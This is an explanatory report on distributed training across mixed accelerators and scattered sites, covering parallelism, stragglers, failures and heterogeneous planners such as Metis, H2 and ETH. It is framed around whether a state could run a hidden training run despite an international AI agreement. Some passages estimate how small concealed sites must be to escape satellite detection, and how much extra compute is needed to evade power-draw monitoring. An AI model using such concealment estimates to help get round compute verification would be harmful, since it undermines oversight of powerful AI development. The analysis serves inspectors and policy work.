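# Training one AI model on mixed chips and scattered sites

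## What a large training run asks of its chips and links

Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers usually put identical chips in one place, connect them with very fast links and train synchronously, which means that all the chips finish a step and combine their results before any starts the next. Synchronous training works poorly when the chips differ in age and speed, and even worse when they are at distant sites. Researchers have worked on both problems since about 2018, and by 2026 some training runs used mixed chips at distant sites.

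Companies want these methods because one site may not have enough power or chips. The methods also matter to anyone drafting an international agreement to limit the training of powerful models, since most such proposals depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors the job of ruling out both hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". How useful such a collection would be for breaking an agreement depends on how well it can act as one cluster and how much longer training would take. Judging either requires a comparison with an ordinary training run.

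### The training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures training text in copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, processed about 3.2 million tokens at each training step, or about 26 copies of the poem.

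A step starts with the forward pass. The tokens go through the model's layers in order, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong those predictions were. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. A full batch rarely fits in memory, so the chips usually work through it in portions and add up the gradients as they go. In the weight update, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes) then adjusts every parameter. Different chips can process tokens from the same batch at the same time, but the steps must run in order because each one needs the weights from the step before.

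No single chip has enough memory to train a large model. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB before training starts. Training needs roughly four to ten times that much additional memory for gradients, optimiser records and intermediate results. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used for comparison in this field, has 80 GB.

### Dividing the work by data, by layer and within a layer

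The simplest way to divide the work is by data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own share of the batch. The replicas have to combine their gradients before each update, or they would turn into different models.

They do so with an all-reduce, in which every participant starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. In the common "ring" version, each chip cuts its list into as many pieces as there are chips and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes them on. After one circuit, each chip holds the finished sum for one piece, and a second circuit distributes the finished pieces to everyone. With p chips, each one sends 2(p − 1)/p times the length of the list, which is less than twice the list however many chips take part. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil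 and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) proves that chips cannot do it with less traffic unless the network equipment does some of the adding. However, the number of hand-overs grows with p, and the sum stays incomplete until the slowest participant has sent its part.

In division by data the list is as long as the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, the gradients come to about 810 GB at two bytes each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work out what that asks of the links. Each replica occupied 128 H100s and a step took 6.2 seconds, so a replica must send and receive about 131 GB every second to keep pace. Three data-centre links of 400 gigabits per second would carry that. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 18 hours to send the gradients of one six-second step. (This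 is the plain version, with no compression and an exchange at every step. Much of the later research consists of giving up one or the other.)

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer, putting the first few layers on one chip, the next few on another, and so on. Intermediate results, called activations, pass forward across each boundary and the matching gradients pass back, so only neighbouring stages need to exchange data. Avesani and colleagues examine a small model of 128 million parameters split into eight such stages, where about 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction for every portion of the batch.

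The forward pass in that example takes 240 milliseconds from end to end, but even the busiest stages work for only 40 of them and spend the rest waiting. Engineers shrink these gaps, or "bubbles", without changing the total traffic, by cutting the batch into smaller pieces and feeding them through one after another, as on an assembly line.

For a large model, this traffic can be far smaller than the gradient traffic. By Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama, the activations at one boundary total about 4.3 GB per replica per step in each direction, compared with 810 GB of gradients. But the next stage cannot compute until its input arrives, so a slow or distant link directly delays the computation.

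Tensor parallelism divides the work within a layer. Several chips each do part of the same matrix multiplication and then combine their partial results, typically with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the same small model, split across eight chips, an all-reduce over 50 MB occurs every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. This quickly becomes impractical over long distances. The model has 12 layers, so one portion of the batch needs 48 all-reduces during about 108 milliseconds of arithmetic. If each exchange crossed an internet connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds, the delays would total 4.8 seconds, more than forty times the arithmetic time, not counting the time to move the data.

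Large runs combine all three. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on 16,384 H100s as 128 replicas of 128 chips each. Developers usually keep tensor groups inside one server or a similarly fast group of chips, and put neighbouring pipeline stages close together. Replicas can sit further apart because they exchange data only once per update, so if a run has to be split between sites, the natural place to split it is between replicas.

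Some developers still consider any such cut a bad trade-off. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, says that capacity spread across regions is no substitute for one contiguous cluster, and the model's developers moved their training from region to region to find one. This is good evidence of what developers prefer when they have a choice, but a government hiding chips from inspectors has fewer options.

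### How much computing, and for how long

Two formulas turn all this into days. The first gives the training compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers):

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the inputs. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, only that fraction counts. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

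The second formula gives the time:

duration = C / (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% even in a good cluster, because chips wait for memory, for the network and for each other. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to estimate training compute, counting operations or working back from chip time, and suggested assuming 30% utilisation for large language models when the true figure is unknown. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI training runs, puts large distributed runs at around 30–50%. The Llama run processed 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds on 16,384 H100s, which works out at about 39%.

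California's SB 53 starts to regulate developers at training runs of 10^26 FLOP, somewhat above the 6.6 × 10^25 that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites as an estimate for GPT-5. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, each rated at 990 trillion FLOP per second, does 7.92 × 10^18 useful operations per second at 40% utilisation. It would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

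This is the baseline for judging a scattered run, and it depends on the 40% figure. The same run would take 195 days at 30% and 117 days at 50%. The number of chips matters more, and with 1,000 H100s the run would take eight years.

For mixed chips, the formula needs a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing speed of one H100. An A100, Nvidia's previous generation, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so it counts as a little under a third of an H100. A stock of 10,000 H100s and about 31,700 A100s therefore adds up to 20,000 H100-equivalents. It would also finish in 146 days, but only if the A100s keep the same utilisation and the H100s never have to wait for them.

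### Why a hidden stock would be mixed and scattered, and why time matters

A government that wanted to hide chips from an agreement would probably have to use whatever chips it could get. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate. Sellers have shipped many more since. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The gap is in public records, and most of those chips may well be in ordinary use. Still, anyone who built a secret stock from them, or from purchases over several years, would end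 up with several generations of hardware.

The need for concealment then favours small sites. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open test, in which a satellite-image classifier found every site above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that a determined state might hide something larger. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips, which draw about 6 megawatts each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Rules that require owners to register clusters above a certain size are another reason to keep sites small.

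Rahman notes that whistleblowers, challenge inspections and financial intelligence are more likely to expose an operation using hidden chips the longer it lasts. If, for illustration, a secret run had a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance would be about 22% over 146 days and about 39% over twice that time. The cheat can shorten the run by adding chips, but more chips mean more sites, staff and purchases to explain. Disguising the run also takes extra compute. At sites where inspectors can measure power draw, the best evasion that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports needs 93% more compute for the same result, and after a day it still escapes detection in only about one run in seven.

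### Idle time and statistical loss

A run on mixed chips or scattered sites can fall behind the baseline in two ways, and readers who confuse the two can easily misread published results.

One loss is idle time, when chips wait for a slower chip, for a message or for a failed machine to restart. The run still needs 10^26 operations and produces the same model, but it finishes later. This loss appears as lower utilisation in the duration formula.

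The other is statistical loss, in which the model learns less from each operation than it would in ordinary synchronous training, even if the chips are busy all day. One possible cause is that replicas have been working from weights that no longer agree. Statistical efficiency is how much a model learns per unit of compute relative to an ordinary synchronous run. At an efficiency of 75%, matching the baseline model takes 1.33 × 10^26 operations.

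Lower utilisation and lower statistical efficiency can delay a run by the same amount. A run that takes 146 days at 40% utilisation takes 195 days if utilisation falls to 30%, or if utilisation stays at 40% but statistical efficiency is 75%. With both losses, it takes 260 days. A report that a system's chips are 95% busy shows only that the system avoids idle time, and a legal threshold in FLOP counts operations regardless of how much the model learned from them.

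Designers can also trade one loss for the other. Replicas that exchange updates less often wait less on a slow link but drift further apart between exchanges. Mixed chips in a single building are a simpler case. As long as they stay in lockstep and process the same batches, the model learns what it would have on identical chips, and nearly all of the loss is idle time.

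## Why one slow chip holds up a synchronous run

A synchronous step takes as long as its slowest participant. Giladi, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *DropCompute*, write the rule as

T = max(T₁, T₂, ..., T_N)

where T is the computing time of the step and T₁ to T_N are the times that the N participants take over their own shares. The rule follows from the all-reduce, which needs every participant's gradients.

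The cost depends on how the software shares out the work. Software written for identical chips gives each one the same amount. If a step contains W operations and there are n chips, each chip gets W/n, and a chip of speed s needs W/(n × s) seconds to do it. The slowest chip therefore sets the step time at W/(n × slowest speed). Dividing W by that time gives the speed of the whole stock, which is n × slowest speed, however fast the other chips are. On paper the stock's speed is the sum of all the speeds, so

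usable fraction = n × (slowest speed) / (sum of speeds)

### H100s and A100s with equal shares

The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 H100s (990 trillion FLOP per second each) with different numbers of A100s (312 trillion each). Speeds are in trillions of FLOP per second.

| Stock | Rated speed | Speed with equal shares | Usable fraction | Against the H100s alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
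| 1,000 H100s | 990,000 | 990,000 | 100% | – |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 A100 | 990,312 | 312,312 | 32% | 68% slower |
| 1,000 H100s, 1,000 A100s | 1,302,000 | 624,000 | 48% | 37% slower |
| 1,000 H100s, 3,000 A100s | 1,926,000 | 1,248,000 | 65% | 26% faster |

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, adding a single A100 to a run on H100s cuts its speed by two-thirds, because each H100 works for 32% of the step and waits for the rest. Adding more A100s makes each share smaller, but the mixed run is faster than the H100s alone only when there are more than about 2.2 A100s for every H100. Adding 3,000 A100s to 1,000 H100s nearly doubles the total rated speed but makes the run only 26% faster. With equal shares, 10,000 H100s and 31,700 A100s would need about 222 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP that they could ideally complete in 146 days.

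Rated speeds exaggerate the gap between the two chips, because a faster chip spends more of its time waiting for data. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports utilisation of about 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, with the best set-up for each. An H100 is therefore about 2.2 times as fast as an A100 in practice, compared with 3.2 times by rated speed. At the lower ratio, the mix with 3,000 A100s would run 85% faster than the H100s alone, but the mix with 1,000 would still be 8% slower.

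The rule also holds inside a replica. If the model is split into pipeline stages, a slow stage delays all the others. *HARP* (2025) gives an example from Megatron, a widely used training system that did not account for differences between chips. Stages on V100s, the generation before the A100, took up to 2.6 times as long as stages on A100s.

Some published figures for idle time don't measure the time lost by mixing chips, though. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) gives an example in which two A100s and two faster H800s are idle for 75% of the time in an equally divided pipeline. That figure is what you would get if a single portion of data passed through four stages, and four identical chips would then be idle just as long.

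*Taming Resource Heterogeneity In Distributed ML Training With Dynamic Batching* (2023) reports a cleaner measurement from a small test. Two machines with Nvidia T4 GPUs and two with P4s took 90 minutes to train an image classifier when they had equal shares of the work, and 20 minutes when the shares matched their speeds. By the formula, this 4.5-fold speedup means one type of GPU was about eight times as fast as the other on this task.

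### Old chips and passing faults

An old chip is slow all the time, so its owner can measure its speed before the run and give it less work. A good chip can also slow down for an hour or a single step, which is much harder to plan for. Engineers call a chip that finishes late a straggler, whatever the cause.

*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes machines in Amazon's clusters that pass the standard health checks but lag behind in real training. Heat is a common cause. A GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz, while one at 77°C had dropped to 1.38 GHz to avoid damage. If computing speed is proportional to clock speed, one such GPU slows the whole run to about 72% of its normal speed. Network faults can be harder to notice. When a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication software reroutes the traffic through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. In one case, this increased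 the time per step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds.

Finding and removing slow machines cut the average step time in one large Amazon job from 17 seconds to 10. But the best average utilisation Liu and colleagues report is 17%, well below the usual 30–50%, so better-tuned clusters would probably gain less.

Even without faults, the wait grows with the number of replicas. Giladi and colleagues approximate it for step times that vary independently around the same average in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 5% of the average, the slowest of 16 replicas would take about 9% longer than average, the slowest of 128 about 13% longer, and the slowest of 1,000 about 16% longer.

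Real delays are more erratic. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017), Chen, Pan and colleagues timed 100 Google machines as they trained an image classifier. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the 100th did so in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds.

### How much time stragglers cost at ByteDance

The most detailed estimate of the total loss comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 language-model training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. ByteDance gives each job GPUs of a single type, so old chips did not cause the delays.

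The company's software recorded the start and end of each computation and transfer, by default in a tenth of the steps. Lin and colleagues then simulated each job as it would have run without stragglers. They set each computation to the average duration for its kind and transfers to their median duration. They then replayed the job, with every operation still waiting for the inputs it needed, and compared the two running times to measure the slowdown. To check the method, they slowed one worker in a test job by three amounts. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

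Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. About 1% of the jobs lost at least 45% of their GPU time to stragglers.

Faulty machines rarely caused the delays. The slowest 3% of workers accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the straggling jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Uneven work was a far more common cause. The last pipeline stage caused most of the delay in 39% of jobs because it has to compute the token probabilities as well as its ordinary layers. Uneven text lengths slowed about another 21%. Computing time grows roughly with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens takes about 32 times as long as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Workers also pause occasionally, at different moments, while Python, the language that controls the training, clears unused memory.

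Engineering can recover some of the lost time. Redistributing texts so that every replica had a similar amount of computing to do sped up one job by 24%, and making all workers clear their memory at the same time sped up another by 13%.

The 10.4% figure may be too low even for ByteDance. Lin and colleagues had to discard many records, and the jobs they kept cover 56% of the GPU-hours. They excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, and their method can't isolate a slow chip inside a tensor group.

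An earlier study by Wu and colleagues found much worse slowdowns. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the study found slow components in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%. But Lin and colleagues point out that this result comes from only 27 large jobs in a cluster where jobs competed for shared resources. ByteDance had a dedicated cluster with ample network capacity, so its results are a good guide to what a well-run site loses but probably understate the losses for chips scattered across sites.

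### Failures that stop the whole run

A broken chip can do more damage than a slow one, because the whole job may have to stop and restart from a saved copy of the weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Slowness was a smaller but constant problem, and midday heat alone changed the run's speed by 1–2%.

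The Llama figures work out to one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. Rahman, assessing a covert run, treats all 419 interruptions as hardware failures. Counting only the 78% attributed to hardware gives a rate closer to one per 65,000 GPU-hours.

Two years later, the interruption rate had changed little. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings work as a single machine. While training its Muse Wonder models there, Meta had an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours. It has since extended that interval to more than 54,000. Goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps, was above 85% in pre-training, the main stage of training on text. It was above 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on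 its own answers.

Because the interval between stops is measured in GPU-hours, larger runs stop more often. At one stop per 47,000 GPU-hours, a run on 20,000 GPUs would stop about every 2.4 hours, and one on 100,000 GPUs about every 28 minutes. If the baseline's 40% utilisation counts only the time when training steps are running, a goodput of 85% would lengthen the 146-day run to about 172 days.

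Prometheus has two generations of Nvidia GPUs, with a third on the way, but a single training job may not mix them. Its staff and spare machines are all in one place, whereas a secret operation with dozens of small sites would have to send people to replace broken machines or keep spares at every site.

### Early remedies and their costs

Chen and colleagues proposed backup workers, meaning that each step starts with a few more machines than it needs. The run updates the model as soon as enough gradients have arrived and discards the late ones. Waiting for fewer gradients shortens each step but makes each update noisier, so training needs more steps. It took about 137,500 steps with 50 gradients per update and 76,200 with 100. Chen and colleagues estimated that a run with 100 machines in total would finish fastest by waiting for 96 gradients and ignoring the last four.

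Each discarded gradient wastes computing. The waste may be acceptable when delays come from passing faults, since a different machine may be late each time. But if older chips are always slower, they would finish late at every step and contribute nothing. Backups also tie up more hardware than they once did, because a replica of a large model occupies many chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, keeping 4% of the 128 replicas in reserve would have taken about five of them, or 640 H100s.

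With *DropCompute*, each worker processes its share in small portions, stops at a fixed time limit and sends the gradients it has finished, so a slow worker loses only the unfinished part of its share. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with up to 200 accelerators, this made training 18% faster before the engineers had tuned the system and 5% faster afterwards. The batch size varies from step to step, but Giladi and colleagues found that this didn't harm the model as long as it trained on the same total number of examples.

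Asynchronous training removes the wait. Dean, Corrado and colleagues found in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012) that many machines in Google's clusters were "waiting for the single slowest machine". In their method, Downpour SGD, each replica fetches the current weights from a central store, computes a gradient and sends it back. The store applies each gradient when it arrives, so a slow or broken replica doesn't delay the others.

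The drawback of asynchronous training is that other replicas change the weights while one replica is still computing its gradient. By the time that gradient arrives, it shows how to improve an older version of the model. Its staleness is the number of updates made in the meantime.

Dean and colleagues found that the method worked very well in practice, though they had little theory to explain why. Chen and colleagues found that stale gradients could harm training. In a run with 40 machines, they measured an average staleness of about 15 updates in the top layer of the network and 39 in the bottom one. When they simulated staleness on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 0.36% with fresh gradients to 0.47% at a staleness of 20 and 0.79% at 50. Training became unstable above a staleness of about 15. On a larger image classifier with 53 machines, asynchronous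 training finished three hours sooner than synchronous training with backups. With 212 machines, it finished 18 hours later, and its final accuracy was about half a percentage point lower.

Mixed chips make staleness uneven. Suppose ten replicas on H100s and ten on A100s train the same model asynchronously, each at a speed proportional to its chip's rating. The other replicas would update the model about 12 times while an H100 replica computed a gradient, and about 41 times while an A100 replica did. The A100s would always be busy, but much of their work would be out of date.

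Maranjyan (2026) observes in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* that most large training is still synchronous. His asynchronous method discards gradients that are too stale, so it also wastes some work.

The damage from staleness also depends on the optimiser. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, delayed every gradient by one step in a model with 360 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.278 with AdamW, long the standard optimiser, but by only 0.012 with Muon, a newer one. With Muon and a correction for the delay, a 10-billion-parameter model matched the final loss of synchronous training. This is strong evidence that slight staleness need not hurt a language model, but a uniform delay of one step is much milder than the long, uneven delays that mixed chips cause.

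A run can also wait for only some of its workers. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (Zhang and Shen, 2025) presents STAR, a system that predicts which workers will be late and chooses how many gradients to collect before each update. Zhang and Shen tested it with small image and language models on 40 identical A100s. Late workers, or stragglers, had added about 32% to training time on these chips, mainly because jobs competed for CPUs and network capacity. Switching to fully asynchronous updates could make the delays worse, because workers that never wait use more of both and slow down other jobs on the same machines.

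In one test with eight workers, updating the model after every gradient took 15,680 seconds and reached 80.3% accuracy, while waiting for all eight workers took 1,960 seconds and reached 88.9%. When some workers were badly delayed, waiting for only some of them could work better. With the weights kept in a central store, STAR reached the target accuracy in 48–84% less time than the systems Zhang and Shen compared it with, and its final accuracy was similar to that of synchronous training. The gains may be smaller on a dedicated cluster, where jobs don't compete for shared resources. Some 2026 systems for distant sites also update the model once enough replicas have sent their results.

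## Dividing the work among unequal chips, 2020 to 2026

A synchronous run can use the full speed of mixed chips if they all finish their work at the same time. Developers can arrange this by giving slower replicas a smaller share of the batch, or slower chips fewer layers of a pipeline. Most systems since 2020 do both, and the hard part has been finding a good division among the huge number possible.

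### Smaller shares of the batch for slower chips

Suppose a batch contains B texts and replica i, which runs at speed sᵢ, processes bᵢ of them. All the replicas finish together when

bᵢ = B × sᵢ / (sum of all speeds)

In the stock of 1,000 H100s and 3,000 A100s, the H100s would take 51% of the batch. Before overheads, the whole stock would then deliver 95% more than the H100s alone, compared with 26% more when every chip gets an equal share.

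Unequal shares also change how the replicas must combine their gradients. Each replica normally averages the gradients of its own texts, and the all-reduce then averages across replicas. Suppose an H100 replica processes 760 texts and an A100 replica 240. A plain average of the two results would give each text on the A100 more than three times as much influence as each text on the H100. The correct average weights each replica's gradient gᵢ by its share of the batch:

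g = (b₁/B) × g₁ + (b₂/B) × g₂ + ...

Apart from rounding, a uniform cluster would compute the same gradient from the same batch, so this method costs nothing in statistical efficiency.

Each chip's share of the batch should be proportional to its measured speed. An H100 is only about 2.2 times as fast as an A100 in practice, so the H100s should take 42% of the batch. Giving them the 51% implied by their rated speeds would leave the A100s waiting and make each step more than a fifth longer than necessary. Planning software therefore usually starts by timing parts of the model on each type of chip.

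### Fewer layers for slower chips

If the chips within a replica differ, a smaller share of the batch for the whole replica doesn't stop its fast chips from waiting for its slow ones. Giving the slow stages of the pipeline fewer layers does. If stage j needs time tⱼ for one portion of data and the pipeline processes m portions, a step takes about

(t₁ + t₂ + ...) + (m − 1) × (slowest t)

The sum in the first bracket is the time the first portion takes to get through the whole pipeline. After that, the slowest stage determines how quickly the remaining portions finish.

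Suppose a 42-layer model is split between one H100, which takes 1 millisecond per layer, and one A100, which takes 3.2. If each chip gets 21 layers, the A100 takes 67 milliseconds per portion of data, and 16 portions take about 1.1 seconds. If the H100 gets 32 layers and the A100 gets 10, each chip takes 32 milliseconds per portion, and all 16 take 0.54 seconds.

But the H100 then has to store more than three times as many layers as the A100, even though it and the larger version of the A100 both have 80 GB of memory. Guo (2025) argues in *Zorse* that efficient training on mixed GPUs needs both unequal pipeline stages and groups of different GPUs that divide the data among themselves.

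### Planning software from HetPipe to Metis

*HetPipe* (2020) presents a system for clusters of weak, mixed GPUs. It groups the GPUs into "virtual workers", each of which runs the model as a pipeline, and divides the data among these workers. *Whale* (2020) describes a production system at the Chinese company Alibaba that assigns work according to each GPU's capacity. This made three models of the time train 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on mixed GPUs.

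A developer has to choose the number of replicas, the stages in each replica, the layers in each stage and the number of chips that share a layer. *AMP* (2022) makes these choices with a search program that uses a cost model, a set of formulas that estimate how long a step would take under a given plan. On uneven clusters or models, its plans ran 1.51 and 1.76 times as fast as plans based on the usual rules of thumb.

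Um, Oh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Metis* that AMP treats every GPU as if it had the average speed, so it cannot identify which ones should get more layers. Their planner, developed at Samsung, times each GPU type separately and balances both layers and data. On 4 to 32 GPUs drawn from three older Nvidia types, training with its plans was on average 2.65 times as fast as with AMP's.

In a smaller test with four GPUs, most of the gain came from balancing the layers between pipeline stages. Each of the two stages had two different GPUs. Whale's method, which balances the data within a stage, gained only about 3% over equal shares. Balancing the layers between the stages as well raised the gain to 22%.

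### Malleus and H2

*Malleus* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adapts uneven division to chips that slow down during a run. It measures how far each GPU lags behind and makes a new plan when that changes by more than 5%. It first groups the GPUs that will share layers and arranges the groups into pipelines. It then assigns layers to stages and data to pipelines using integer programming, which finds the best whole-number solution. Planning takes 10–30 seconds on ordinary processors while training continues, and moving the weights takes another 1–5 seconds.

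Li and colleagues tested this on 64 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, and slowed some of them by running extra programs. A training step for a model with 110 billion parameters normally took 19.2 seconds. With nine GPUs slowed, it took 106.1 seconds under Megatron, which divides the work equally, and 22.3 seconds under Malleus. It would have taken 21.7 seconds if the work had been divided perfectly according to the GPUs' remaining speed. Malleus reached at least 90% of the ideal performance in every test.

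The headline average speed-up of 2.63 to 5.28 times is relative to software that kept the slow GPUs and gave them full shares of the work. Engineers would probably restart Megatron without the affected machines instead, and the average speed-up over that approach was 1.15 to 1.63 times. The GPUs all had the same memory and software, so this was an easier problem than mixing GPUs from different generations or makers.

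In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a harder mix at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with four chip designs they call A, B, C and D. Each pipeline stage contains only one type, so different types pass activations to each other but never have to perform an all-reduce together. The chips with the most memory run the early stages, which have to store more intermediate results.

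H2's planner searches the possible plans depth-first, following one series of choices to the end before going back to try another. It picks a number of replicas and then, for each chip type, the number of chips that share a layer. Those choices fix the number of stages. The planner then assigns layers so that computing times match, moves some layers if a chip would run out of memory, and estimates the step time. It keeps the plan with the lowest estimate. For 1,408 chips, the search took about 12 seconds. In a test on a cluster of that size, replacing the uneven pipeline with a uniform one made each step 26% longer.

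Tang and colleagues trained a model with 100 billion parameters on mixed clusters and on separate clusters of 256 chips, one for each chip type. The mixed clusters achieved 109% of the combined performance of the corresponding separate clusters with 768 chips of three types, and 104% with 1,024 chips of four types.

They could exceed 100% because a lack of memory had slowed some of the separate clusters. Chip D is rated at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of an A100 but has only 32 GB of memory. On its own, it had to keep moving data to the host computer's memory, and it processed fewer tokens per second than chip B, which is rated below an A100. In a mixed pipeline, chips with plenty of memory can take the stages that need it most.

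The mixed clusters also used larger batches, equal to the separate clusters' batches combined. When Tang and colleagues kept the batch at the 2 million tokens that each separate cluster used, the results fell to 90% and 77%. These lower results are probably the better guide to a very large run, since 2 million tokens on 1,024 chips is about 2,000 per chip, and Llama 3.1 405B had only about 1,000.

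The four-type cluster reached 104% of the separate clusters' speed but still ran far below its chips' rated speed. It did about 67 trillion useful operations per second per chip, counting six operations per parameter per token. Tang and colleagues give the chips' ratings only as ranges, so utilisation was somewhere between 19% and 34%, compared with the 40% assumed for the baseline run.

### Why ETH balances data instead of layers

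In October 2026, Yu, Zhao and colleagues argued in *ETH* that planners had relied too much on giving chips different numbers of layers. They write that over five years chips have become about 16 times as fast, but their memory has grown less than fivefold. A fast chip may therefore lack the memory for the extra layers its speed would justify.

Metis and another planner, *HexiScale* (2024), were tested on mixed Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors. The slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest for a model with 350 million parameters, and about 1.9 times as long for one with 175 billion. Without the memory limit, Metis kept the ratio between 1.09 and 1.13 at every size, so memory caused most of the imbalance.

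Layers are also large units for balancing work between stages. A model with 13 billion parameters may have 40 layers split evenly across eight stages, so moving one layer changes a stage's load by 20%. A batch can be divided more finely. In the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Yu and colleagues examined, the batch size was at least 48 times the number of layers. Giving a pipeline more data also takes no extra memory, because the pipeline processes the data in portions, one after another, and holds only those in progress.

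The advantage shrinks when many replicas share the batch. At about 8,000 tokens per text, each of Llama's 128 replicas had about 16 texts per step, so moving one text would change a replica's load by 6%, which is still a much finer adjustment than 20%.

ETH divides the chips into several pipelines, each with a full copy of the model, and lets the pipelines differ in their chips and layout. For each possible grouping, it looks for good stages within every pipeline. It then assigns the batch greedily, giving each new portion to the pipeline where it would delay the end of the step least. After assigning the whole batch, it adjusts the stages to fit each pipeline's share.

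An exhaustive search could take longer than the training itself. To save time, ETH's search reuses results for pipelines it has already examined and skips groupings that look slower than the best plan so far. It found a plan for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 200 seconds, while Metis took more than two hours.

ETH trained models 1.20 to 1.84 times as fast as Metis and 1.36 to 2.00 times as fast as HexiScale on sets of 4 to 1,024 chips that combined two Ascend types. It was 1.41 to 1.73 times as fast as Metis on A100s mixed with RTX 3090s, gaming cards with about a quarter of the A100's rated speed. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, its loss differed from the other systems' by about 0.1% over 2,000 steps.

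These are comparisons with other planners, so they don't show how much of the chips' combined speed ETH recovers. The Ascend chips are also fairly similar, with the fastest rated only a third above the slowest. On the Nvidia GPUs, Yu and colleagues tried a much simpler plan that puts each chip type in its own pipelines. It matched ETH on two of five models, and ETH was 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast on the other three. A developer with H100s and A100s could therefore get much of the benefit without an elaborate planner.

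Finding a good way to divide the work becomes harder as the number of chips and chip types grows. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that there are over 10^110 ways to divide an 80-layer model among 1,024 chips in three clusters. Its planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples series of choices and spends more time on those that have given good estimates.

HetAuto was tested on 736 Nvidia and Ascend chips of four types, in clusters with fairly slow links between them. It searched for two and a half hours and found a plan that ran 1.57 times as fast as the best uniform division. With 64 chips of two types, its plan ran 1.19 times as fast. Metis did not finish its search on the larger system within 12 hours, and its best plan by then was slower than uniform division. HetAuto's estimates of the step time were off by as much as 35%, and the errors were larger in the largest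 system.

### SWARM: sending work to whichever chip is free

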